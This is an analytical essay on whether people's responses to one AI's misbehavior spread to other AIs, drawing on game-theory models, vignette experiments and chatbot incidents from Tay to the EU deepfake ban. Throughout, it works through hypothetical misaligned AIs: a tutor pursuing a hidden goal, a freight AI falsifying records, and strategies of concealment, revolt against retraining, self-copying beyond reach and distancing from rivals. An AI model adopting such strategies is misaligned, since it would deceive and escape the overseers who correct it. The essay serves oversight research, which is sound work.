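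An inmate who smokes gains 6 and loses only 1 from his own smoking, so he would rather smoke no matter what the others do. But if all ten smoke, each gains 6 and loses 10, leaving him 4 worse off than if nobody had. The guards have put the inmates in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting although everyone would be better off if nobody did. The penalty also gives every inmate a reason to mind his neighbor's smoking, which none of them had before.

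Each inmate must also decide whether to control the others. Suppose one inmate can stop the other nine from smoking by nagging and threatening them, which costs him 3 and saves him 9. Giving up his own cigarettes would cost him 6 and save him 1. So if nobody else is enforcing the ban, he would rather enforce it on others than obey it. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing a rule is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in keeping it, and suggested that hypocrisy may play a crucial role in getting collective action started. The second-order problem is free riding on other members' enforcement. A misaligned AI could be similarly hypocritical, blocking or reporting other AIs while quietly pursuing its own goal, so restraining others is weak evidence that an AI is safe.

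Inmates who can press each other to stop smoking can also press each other to resist. They might all refuse to work until the guards drop the penalty, and threaten anyone who gives in. In Heckathorn's 1988 model, collective punishment is stable only if members prefer compliance to both revolt and passivity. Suppose the inmates can share the work of enforcing the ban, which lowers each inmate's payoff by 0.3. A revolt would end the penalty and let them all smoke, but it would also harm each of them. The table gives the result for each inmate under three sets of conditions.

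| What the inmates do | Revolt costs each 8 | Revolt costs each 4 | Revolt costs each 8, and the guards take 5 from each even if nobody smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so all of them smoke | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Enforce the ban on one another | −0.3 | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| Revolt | −2 | +2 | −2 |

When a revolt costs each inmate 8 and the guards don't punish a smoke-free dormitory, the inmates do best to enforce the ban. If a revolt cost only 4, they would revolt. They would also revolt at a cost of 8 if the guards punished them whether or not anyone smoked, because obeying would no longer protect them. If smoking were worth only 3 to each inmate, they would enforce the ban even when a revolt cost 4, because revolting would leave each of them with −1.

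Harsher penalties give the inmates more reason to organize, but don't determine whether they organize to enforce the ban or to revolt. If each smoker lowered every inmate's payoff by 2 instead of 1, doing nothing would leave each of them at −14. Enforcing the ban would still leave them at −0.3, and a revolt that took 8 from each inmate's payoff would still leave them at −2. In Heckathorn's model, the best response also depends on the group's size and cohesion. When members have a lot of influence over one another, it is easier for them both to enforce a rule and to revolt.

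Groups often turn their influence against a rule. A project on peer pressure listed in Grantome, a database of research grants, cites students who support one another's drinking and workers whose norms hold down output. Rewards can have this effect as well as penalties. In the simulations behind *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms*, rewarding individuals for working toward a common good sometimes led the group to enforce norms against it. Rivalry is one possible cause. If a manager gives a prize to the fastest worker, each worker has a reason to discourage the others from working fast. Similarly, if people kept only the best-behaved AI and retired the others, each AI would have a reason to want its rivals to behave badly.

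A misaligned AI with a single goal would lose more by obeying than an inmate in the dormitory would. An inmate who gives up smoking still has other things he wants, but an AI tutor that stops making its quizzes easier gives up the only thing it was after. By Heckathorn's logic, so large a loss favors revolt. But a revolt would also bring large losses, and would probably fail as long as people can retrain or shut down the AIs involved. Concealment may involve smaller losses than obedience or revolt, since the guards punish only the smoking they find.

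### Two ways of keeping the peace

Heckathorn's guards impose penalties and the inmates respond. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin studied a more equal relationship in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), which examines how two ethnic groups can deal with each other peacefully when any individual might cheat. Their model repeatedly pairs people, sometimes with a member of their own group and sometimes with an outsider. People can recognize individuals within their own group, but they know outsiders only as members of the other group, so they can't later identify an outsider who cheated them.

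The model has two equilibria in which the groups cooperate. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. In a simplified example, two villages have ten traders each. Each trader makes one deal a week, 70 percent of the time with someone from their own village and 30 percent of the time with someone from the other. An honest deal is worth 10 to each side. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 15, and the partner loses 5. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each week there is a 90 percent chance that the villages will trade the next week, so a trader can expect nine more weeks on average.

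In the spiral equilibrium, everybody expects all trade between the villages to end for good if one trader cheats someone from the other village. A trader who cheats gains an extra 5 now but loses 0.3 × 10 × 9 = 27 in later trade, so nobody cheats. The threat is believable because a breakdown would sustain itself. When each village expects the other to cheat, a trader loses 5 by dealing honestly with an outsider and nothing by trying to cheat, so no single trader can restore trust.

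Fear of a breakdown deters cheating only if there is enough trade to lose. If 5 percent of deals were between the villages, the cheat would gain 5 and lose only 4.5. An accident can also cause a breakdown. If a crate of fruit spoils on the road and the buyer takes it for a fraud, the 20 traders lose 27 each, or 540 altogether.

In the in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's village does nothing because it expects the cheat's own neighbors to punish him, and they do. For a week, any neighbor who deals with him cheats him, and he has to deal honestly or face another week of the same. In each such deal he loses 5 instead of gaining 10, a difference of 15. When he is deciding whether to cheat, his expected loss from the punishment is 0.9 × 0.7 × 15 = 9.45, more than the 5 he would gain by cheating.

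Nobody has a reason to depart from this arrangement either. The neighbors punish the cheat because they make 15 by doing so, compared with 10 from an honest deal. The cheat submits because resisting would save him 5 once but bring another week of punishment, an expected loss of 9.45. If a trader from the victim's village took revenge by cheating the next outsider, his own neighbors would punish him. The spoiled crate now leads to a week of punishment for one unlucky trader, and the two villages go on trading.

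The spiral resembles a response to AI misbehavior with a spread of 1, since the loss reaches every member of the offender's group. But collective punishment deters AIs less well than it deters traders. It deters a trader because he shares in the loss of trade he causes. If people catch the freight AI and retrain it, it has already lost everything it wanted, and a crackdown on the tutor adds nothing to its loss. The wider response can influence only the bystanders, by giving them a reason to restrain or avoid the freight AI beforehand.

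In Fearon and Laitin's model, a group polices its own members without any threat to the group as a whole. Outsiders have to hold back and trust the offender's group to deal with him. In Levinson's account, the threat of a penalty on the whole group gets its members to act. People might combine the two by leaving other AIs alone as long as those AIs restrained their own offenders, and cracking down on all of them if they didn't. But people would then have to leave other AIs to deal with some offenses, which would be reckless if those AIs were hiding goals of their own.

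### What policing would require of AIs

Several features of village life let traders police one another, and AIs would need most of them too. One is that neighbors know who cheated. The freight AI's records are on its maker's servers, where the freight company's staff and auditors can read them but the tutor can't. Members of a group usually know more about an offender than outsiders do, but when the members are AIs at different companies, outsiders know more. An AI that reviews another's work or shares a task with it can learn more about it, but may still be unable to tell which of a thousand identical copies did something, or whether a message really comes from the system it names.

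Knowing who misbehaved is of little use without some leverage over the offender. The neighbors could hurt the cheat because 70 percent of his deals were with them. If only 20 percent had been, he would have lost 2.7 from a week of punishment, and cheating would have left him better off. The tutor has no dealings with the freight AI, so it has nothing to withhold. It could report the freight AI if it somehow learned of the misconduct, but people would then be the ones restraining it. AIs that work together inside one company have more leverage, since they can refuse each other's requests or reject each other's work, though copies that share a hidden goal would have little reason to use it.

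The neighbors gained directly from punishing the cheat. An AI that restrains another would usually be worse off for it unless people gave it credit. In the previous section, the tutor calculated that reporting the freight AI could be the best or the worst of its choices, depending on the credit. People can give credit only if they know that one AI restrained another. To get credit for quietly blocking another AI's attempt to escape, an AI would have to explain how it knew of the attempt, and perhaps why it had the power to stop it. If AIs couldn't rely on getting credit, they would be like inmates whose guards punish the whole dormitory whether or not the inmates restrain one another.

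Policing also breaks down if members lose little by leaving the group. If the cheat lost only 3 by moving to a third village, he would keep 2 of his extra 5, and his neighbors would never get the chance to punish him. An AI can't stop being an AI, and people decide which systems they class together, but an AI can in effect leave the group by copying itself to servers beyond people's reach or by persuading people that it is different from the offender. The second method, distancing, makes a discriminating response harder to design. People strengthen policing when they reward AIs for helping to catch offenders, but if they spare any AI that keeps its own record clean, they give it less reason to care what the others do.

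Finally, the members have to expect their dealings to last. If the chance of another week's trade were 30 percent instead of 90, even a punishment that lasted as long as the trade did would cost the cheat only about 4.5, so he would cheat. A model that expects its maker to replace it within months is in much the same position, unless it expects its successor to carry on its goal. The others also have to remember the offense to punish it over time, which an AI that forgets each conversation can't do unless somebody keeps a record for it.

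## Experiments on how people judge all AIs by one

Other AIs have a reason to restrain an AI that misbehaves, or to keep away from it, only if people hold its conduct against them. Several research teams have tested whether people do, mostly with vignettes (short written scenarios). Participants typically read about a failure by one AI and then answer questions about a different AI.

### Mistakes by government algorithms

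*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 such preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state recalculated her needs. Some read that an algorithm had made the calculation, as happened in the real case, and others read that a person had. Those who read about the algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to get its calculations wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Those who read about the person rated a person doing that job. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

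The same gap appeared in a nationally representative American sample (4.81 against 4.30) and in studies of unemployment benefits, family assistance and consumer complaints. The gap was modest, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation among individual answers) of 0.32 to 0.65 in the main studies. At a d of 0.35, a random participant who read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than a random participant who read about a person roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two groups had answered alike.

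These ratings don't measure how much the effect of a failure spread, because every participant read about one. No comparison group rated the Kentucky algorithm without reading about a failure, so some of the gap may be distrust of algorithms that the participants already had.

### Why one algorithm's failure counts against another

People tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as more alike than members of their own. Longoni and colleagues think this explains their results, because people who see all algorithms as much the same would take a fault in one as a sign of a fault in another. In one study, 502 people rated algorithms that do this kind of work as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than people who do it (4.46). Statistically, that difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in how likely they thought a second failure was. But participants rated similarity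 after predicting the failure, so some may have called the algorithms alike to justify their prediction.

A further experiment, with 403 people, is more convincing because it changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that different states use different contractors, whose algorithms have so little in common that it would be hard to put them in one group. Their average rating of the second algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 among people who didn't read this, and was statistically no different from the 4.45 that others gave a person. A general dislike of algorithms should have survived that information. So at least part of the gap, about 0.6 of a point here, seems to come from people carrying one algorithm's failure over to another. (The statement was a strong one, and it came close to telling participants what to answer.)

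Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants rated an error less likely when the second algorithm would only advise an official who made the final decision (4.30) than when it would decide alone (5.39), and about as likely as when a person did the whole job (4.60). They may have been rating the official rather than the algorithm.

These results suggest that the tutoring company could easily distance itself from the freight company by announcing that it trains its AI differently, or that a teacher approves every quiz. What participants read about contractors changed their answers even though they had no way to check it. If the public accepts such statements as readily, a company can keep some suspicion from spreading to its AI without examining the AI, and a misaligned tutor would benefit as much as a sound one. Regulators and engineers should be harder to convince, since they can ask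 for evidence.

How people judge other systems also depends on whom they hold responsible for an error. In a supplementary study, 299 people read about the same benefits error as the work of an algorithm, a person or a brand, and rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average ratings were 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand. News coverage that blames the freight company for the false freight records might therefore do less harm to the tutor than coverage that blames an AI.

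### Deliberate harm

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested deliberate misconduct, which is closer than a mistaken benefits calculation to what the freight AI did when it altered its records to hide its actions. In the first study, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its coworkers' work, and many employees were scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant followed standard procedure to download the software it needed.

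Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of its kind, were to act immorally in various ways, such as breaking the law against the orders of someone in authority. The second study named the assistant Ezal and had all 684 participants rate both AIs in general and humans in general, instead of only assistants of its kind. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the assistant's own group.

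| Group that participants rated | After neutral conduct | After deliberate harm | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first study, suspicion rose toward both kinds of assistant, and the two increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.07). In the second, suspicion spread to AIs in general but hardly to humans in general. That difference was significant but small as measured by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after removing what the other factors explain. The harm explained 65 percent of the remaining variation in ratings of Ezal and 6 percent in ratings of the groups. The difference between AIs and humans in how far suspicion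 spread explained 4 percent.

The second study does allow a rough estimate of spread, because it included a neutral condition. When participants read that Ezal was an AI, the harm raised their rating of Ezal by 2.79 points and their rating of AIs in general by 1.10, or about 39 percent as much. When Ezal was human, the figure was about 3 percent. If people's responses followed their ratings, the spread between AIs would be about 0.4. Replacing the 0.6 in the tutor's earlier calculation with 0.4 would reduce its loss from staying silent from 30 to 20. Distancing itself, with a loss of 15, would still be better, though by less.

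The double standard that Manoli and colleagues describe is that one case changed participants' views of AIs in general more than their views of humans in general. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants rated AIs as less prone to wrongdoing (3.61) than humans (4.15). The paper tentatively suggests that views of AIs changed more because AIs seem more alike than humans do, and because people have too little experience of AIs to have settled views of them.

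Limited experience with AIs could by itself explain why one AI's misbehavior makes people suspicious of others. For someone who has known 1,000 people and found 100 of them untrustworthy, one more bad case raises the share from 10 percent to 10.1 percent. If the same person has known 10 AIs and found one untrustworthy, one more bad case raises the share from 10 percent to 18 percent. If lack of experience is the main cause, suspicion should spread less as people get to know more AIs, but if people see AIs as all alike, the spread could persist for a long time.

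The harm also reduced how much consideration participants thought AIs deserved. Their agreement with statements such as that AIs in general should be treated with respect fell from 4.28 to 3.65. Agreement with the corresponding statements about humans fell from 6.59 to 6.34, which was not a significant change. People who have just read about one AI's sabotage may therefore be less troubled by a crackdown that affects innocent AIs.

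### Related experiments

In four later experiments in different settings, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people generalized more from an AI's errors than from a human's. The researchers attribute this largely to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. If they are right, a company might protect its AI better by showing that it had fixed a similar fault than by stressing how different its AI was.

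In other experiments, participants watched algorithms perform instead of reading about them. In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), as described in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), people worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks, and poor performance by one made them less willing to use unrelated ones. This is closer to the case of the freight AI and the tutor, which do different jobs, than to the case of the Arkansas and Kentucky algorithms, which do the same job.

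Biswas and colleagues studied how beliefs about a single AI carry over from one task to the next. Their 240 participants used a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed by task. For every 10 points higher that participants rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Within a task, they revised their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule recommends. People can thus be slow to learn from evidence about one task and still apply what they learned to another task where it may not hold.

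### Whether knowledge narrows the effect

The evidence so far doesn't show that people who understand AI generalize less from one system's failure. Longoni and colleagues gave their 502 participants a 16-question test on AI and algorithms. The average score was just under 10, and high scorers generalized from the failure about as much as low scorers. In another study, 202 people who worked or had trained in computing and technology showed a gap about the same size as the general public's (d = 0.34). Discomfort with technology made more difference. The gap was statistically reliable only among people who scored above 3.17 on a five-point discomfort scale, where the average was 3.41.

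The paper acknowledges that the test did not cover everyday familiarity with products such as Siri and Alexa. The test also does not show whether someone who uses several companies' AIs every day would tell them apart. In the contractor experiment, a specific claim about how the systems differed changed people's answers, and someone can know a lot about AI in general without knowing how particular systems differ.

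Engineers who know that systems from different makers can fail together could generalize from one AI to others more than the public does, and may have good reason to. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* reports on a team led by Rishi Bommasani that studied groups of deployed vision, language and speech models and found patterns of failure that don't show up when researchers examine one model at a time. Longoni and colleagues, by contrast, consider it unlikely that government algorithms resemble one another, since agencies hire different contractors or build their own. On that view, people who judge one government algorithm by another's failure are making a mistake.

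### From ratings to responses

A rating on a seven-point scale has no consequences for the participant or for any AI. The closest these experiments come to measuring behavior is asking people whether they would use a service. Longoni and colleagues had 201 parents and expectant parents read about errors in Michigan, then asked whether they would apply for family assistance in their own state if they needed it. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, the average was 3.97 if their state used an algorithm and 2.93 if it used a person. Only about 30 percent of that gap was explained by the expectation that their own state's algorithm would also make errors. Many of the parents may have preferred a human to decide.

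*Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of research on environmental habits, in which adopting one green behavior made people intend to adopt others but did not necessarily lead them to do so. The review also covers experiments in which friendly contact with one robot improved people's opinion of robots in general. If that holds for AIs, a misaligned AI would benefit from the good conduct of other AIs as well as suffer from their misconduct, so it would have a reason to want its rivals to behave well, or at least to appear to.

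The people in these experiments also don't decide what happens to an AI. The tutoring company's managers, for example, can order an audit, know which training methods the two companies share, and have to weigh the expense of retraining against the damage from a scandal. A legislator has to choose a rule and find votes for it. These decision-makers might generalize less than the public because they have better evidence, or more because they would take the blame for a second incident. Public suspicion can still influence them through votes and sales.

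Opinion polls have the advantage that respondents hear about an incident from the news and have time to forget it. Manoli and colleagues collected their ratings in the same session as the vignette, and they suggest testing whether the effect lasts for weeks or months. Asking the same poll question before and after a real incident would help with that, but the results could be hard to interpret. If a second company's AI misbehaved in the same weeks, researchers could not tell whether people distrusted it because of the first incident or because of its own behavior. And if trust in AI fell from 50 percent to 40 after the freight scandal, that would not show whether anyone wanted the tutor retrained, or had even thought about tutoring software.

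## How far responses to chatbot incidents have spread

Since 2016, several chatbots have failed in ways that made news around the world. The way companies and governments then treated other chatbots is more direct evidence of spread than ratings from volunteers, though it is patchy. The public record probably misses some milder responses, because a company that quietly retests its own model after a rival's scandal has little reason to announce it.

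### A five-step scale

The responses to real incidents are too varied for anyone to put an exact figure on their spread. It is easier to record who acted and against whom, on a scale with five steps:

1. The developer changes or withdraws only the product that failed.
2. The developer also changes its other products, including ones it has yet to release.
3. Rival developers change their own products by choice.
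4. A regulator or court acts against the offending firm.
5. A regulator or legislature acts on the whole class of products.

One incident can lead to responses at several steps. In the invented case, the freight company retrained its AI (step 1), and the tutoring company chose to follow (step 3).

The steps run roughly from the least to the most formal response, but a more formal response doesn't always spread further. At step 3 a rival's AI can lose its goal, while at step 4 it loses nothing directly and may even gain users. Step 4 still matters to rivals because a ruling against one firm can become a precedent for the rest. Only step 5 reaches rivals that would have preferred to do nothing.

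### Failures that stayed with one company

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline and apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of how people respond to AI failures, notes that no regulation applied to Tay. Microsoft already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and left it running. According to an essay from Santa Clara University, some press coverage called XiaoIce "nicer" or "kinder" than Tay, so the comparison may have helped XiaoIce. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided subjects such as politics and religion. Tay's failure reached step 2, but there is no sign that a rival changed anything.

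In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, built on a model from OpenAI and known inside the company as "Sydney". In long conversations it declared its love for a reporter and made the threats of blackmail and ruin mentioned earlier. Microsoft told users in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it capped conversations at 5 turns (a question and its reply) per session and 50 per day. A Bloomberg reporter found that the chatbot stopped replying at any mention of feelings or the name Sydney, in a story carried by the South China Morning Post. Microsoft soon loosened the caps. Five days later it announced a rise to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*, and the daily cap later rose to 100 and then 120, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*.

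Google's rival chatbot, Bard, opened on March 21, 2023 (Liedtke, 2023, *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*). It too capped the number of exchanges in a dialogue. Google might have copied Microsoft's remedy, which would be a step 3 response, or it might have met the same problem in its own tests. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google said only that the cap would help keep conversations helpful and on topic.

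In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced images of racially diverse Nazis. Richards and colleagues think Google may have overcorrected for biased outputs. Google admitted the inaccuracies, stopped Gemini from making images of people, and restored the feature for some users that August. Reporters soon got similar errors from Meta's image generator, but these drew a much smaller reaction.

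OpenAI's GPT-4o had a fault that other models probably shared. After an update in April 2025, it flattered users so much that it praised bad ideas and supported a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within four days. It traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a case of reward misspecification. It also promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block future launches, so the response reached step 2. That summer Anthropic tested models from both companies and found some flattery in nearly all of them, but no rival is known to have withdrawn a model because of what GPT-4o did.

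In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts, apologized and blamed a change that had led Grok to echo the tone of users' posts. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content the same week, but over insults to President Erdoğan rather than the antisemitic posts. Otherwise the consequences were slight, even for xAI. It launched its next model a day after the posts, and within a week the US Defense Department announced contracts of up to $200 million each for xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

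### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the regulator's concerns included unlawful processing of personal data, the lack of any barrier to minors, and a bug that had shown some users the titles of another user's chats. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy.

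Of these faults, only the bug was clearly unique to OpenAI. Other developers had also trained models on personal data gathered from the web. Regulators in several other countries reacted to the Italian order, but they all looked at ChatGPT and not at other products. Clifford Chance (2023), a law firm, reported that Canada's privacy commissioner had opened an investigation, that France's authority had received two complaints, and that the French, German and Irish authorities had asked their Italian counterparts about the order. On April 13 the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities set up a task force, which was also specific to ChatGPT, according to Digital Watch's *European Data Protection Board launches Task Force on ChatGPT*. Reed Smith, another law firm, pointed out that the Italian order also concerned organizations that used ChatGPT or let their employees use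 it.

The Garante offered to lift the order if OpenAI met its conditions by April 30, according to its *ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April. By then, DW reported, OpenAI had explained its use of data more fully, let users keep their conversations out of training, and added age checks for people in Italy. OpenAI applied its changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports. The court found that Italy had no jurisdiction but did not rule that OpenAI was innocent, according to PPC Land.

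Regulators applied the same law to ChatGPT's rivals separately. In June 2023 Google postponed Bard's launch in the European Union after Ireland's authority asked for more information about privacy, and in January 2025 the Garante ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It's hard to say how much the ChatGPT case contributed, because the law would have applied to both products anyway. Regulators enforcing an existing law usually deal with one firm at a time, so an industry-wide fault can lead to a series of step 4 responses without ever reaching step 5.

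### Companion chatbots and minors

Harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, has drawn the clearest example of a broad response, though that response began with lawsuits against single firms. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companion platforms have since settled five wrongful-death cases. Italy has also fined the companion app Replika €5 million.

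Several companies then restricted young users. Soon after the lawsuit against it, OpenAI said it was working on corrective measures. Tech Xplore's *US regulator probes AI chatbots over child safety concerns* (2025) reports that the company had noticed that in long exchanges ChatGPT no longer reliably suggested a mental health service to users who mentioned suicidal thoughts. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations. Meta had tightened its rules for teenagers in August, after Reuters revealed that its internal guidelines allowed romantic conversations with children.

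Each company had a scandal of its own to deal with, so it may not have been following its rivals by choice. OpenAI had ten months' warning from the Character.AI lawsuit but brought in parental controls only after a family sued OpenAI itself. The evidence that these companies reached step 3 is therefore weaker than it appears from the sequence of events.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treated the companies as a group. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) reports that on September 11, 2025, the agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they tested their chatbots for harm to minors, limited use by children, informed parents and made money from users' engagement. Neither the Florida nor the California lawsuit had named Snap or xAI,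 yet both received the same demands as OpenAI, which is a spread of 1. The response was mild, however, because the FTC described the orders as part of a study without a specific law enforcement purpose, and no company had to change its model. The idea also partly predated the publicity around the OpenAI lawsuit. According to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), one commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had already called for a study of this kind.

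California went further by enacting SB 243 in October 2025. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to an AI if that might not be obvious, have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind minors to take a break at least every three hours. The law also gives people a right to sue, and Mills points out that they can do so without waiting for a regulator. New York and Connecticut have passed their own laws. These laws are step 5 responses because they bind even operators whose chatbots have never harmed anyone.

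Laws on companion chatbots would do little about a hidden goal, however. Such a law might not cover the misaligned tutor. If it did, the tutor's maker would have to add warnings and reminders, but the quizzes would be as easy as before. A response that changes what users see, but not how developers train the model, barely hinders a misaligned AI, however widely the response spreads.

Governments have also continued to act against single firms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and encourages dangerous behavior, according to Elbadil's Arabic news report *تحقيق فيدرالي يستهدف أنتروبك وأوبن إيه آي بسبب مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The complaint resembles the one about GPT-4o's flattery 18 months earlier, and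 this lawsuit is also against OpenAI alone.

### From Grok's images to a European ban

Around the turn of 2026, people on X used Grok to undress real people in photographs. Grok contributed to millions of sexually explicit images made without consent, some of them of minors, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). One fake image showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. xAI restricted the feature in January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations into X.

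The response, until then aimed at one firm, became broader because the European Union was already revising its AI Act, for reasons that had little to do with Grok, and members of the European Parliament could add a ban to the revision. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the ban's architects, said he wanted to ban the technology itself instead of reprimanding platforms, in effect arguing for a move from step 4 to step 5. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, the revision won approval in May 2026, and the ban has applied since December 2.

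New provisions of the EU AI Act prohibit selling or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). They also affect makers of general image generators. A provider may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A company that breaches the rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*).

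The ban thus distinguishes between systems, even though it applies to the whole class. A developer whose image generator already refuses such requests has little to change, while one without safeguards must add them or leave the market. Distancing also rests on firmer evidence here than in the vignette experiments, because a regulator can test whether an image generator will undress somebody. A hidden goal is much harder to test for, so a ban on misaligned AIs could not separate aligned from misaligned systems as easily.

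Early enforcement shows that a rule for a whole class of systems may not affect them all equally. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act. The European Commission meanwhile sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about undressing apps on their services. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban at least to make large companies think more about safeguards. If this pattern holds, obscure offenders may escape the ban while well-known and fairly careful companies have to take it seriously.

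### What makes a response broad

The table compares the eight cases. The last column covers only bills aimed at the particular harm, because the EU was drafting general AI rules for much of the period.

| Case | Steps reached | People harmed | Did other companies' systems have the fault? | Was a suitable bill in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | 1, 2 | People it insulted | Unclear | No |
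| Bing's Sydney, 2023 | 1, perhaps 3 | A few users | Probably | No |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 1, 4 | Users, and people in the training data | Largely | No, existing law applied |
| Gemini's images, 2024 | 1 | Nobody in particular | At least one did | No |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | 1, 2 | Users who took its advice | To some degree | No |
| Grok's posts, 2025 | 1, 4 | Jews and others it insulted | Apparently not | No |
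| Companion chatbots, 2024–26 | 1, 4, 5, perhaps 3 | Children and teenagers, some of whom died | Yes | Yes |
| Grok's sexualized images, 2026 | 1, 4, 5 | Women and children | In undressing apps, much less in leading rivals | Yes |

Engineers have reason to respond broadly when several systems are likely to share a fault, but shared faults don't explain much of the spread here. Flattery, confusion in long conversations and training on personal data were all common to several companies, and the responses stayed narrow. The type of harm and who suffered it fit the pattern better. Both cases at step 5 involved children, together with death or sexual abuse. The two Grok cases involved the same company and product, about six months apart. The antisemitic posts led to very little and the images led to a ban across a continent, so the difference can't come from xAI's reputation or from Grok's being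 an AI. Italy's order is a partial exception, since it also mentioned minors, though only as one concern among several.

A bill in progress also seems to matter. The LessWrong post on warning shots argued that an alarming event leads to action only if somebody has a policy ready. A California senator had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, months before the OpenAI lawsuit. But a bill may exist because its subject already moves legislators, as the subject of SB 243 did after the death in Florida, so it may not be an independent cause. Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of children, grave harm and ready bills, which all appear together.

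The database that Richards and colleagues studied suggests another cause. In 9.4 percent of its incidents, nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system, and 80 percent of those involved deepfakes. Incidents with unknown makers made up 29 percent of those with recorded responses, about three times their share of the database. In 2023, for example, when students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, parents organized, the police investigated and lawmakers took up the issue, although they had no company to blame. Similarly, in Miceli and Segerson's model, an authority that can't find the offender is more inclined to act against the group. On this view, Grok gave legislators a well-known example of a harm that came mostly from makers they couldn't reach.

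How much an industry restrains itself may also matter. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) contrasts deepfakes, where companies did little to regulate themselves after new image generators came out, with self-driving cars, where fatal crashes led to quick pauses. Uber stopped its road tests within nine days after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Toyota and Nvidia also suspended theirs, although neither company's cars had hit her. Their suspensions are a clearer example of step 3 than any of the chatbot cases, perhaps because the danger was physical and each company could see that its own cars might also kill someone.

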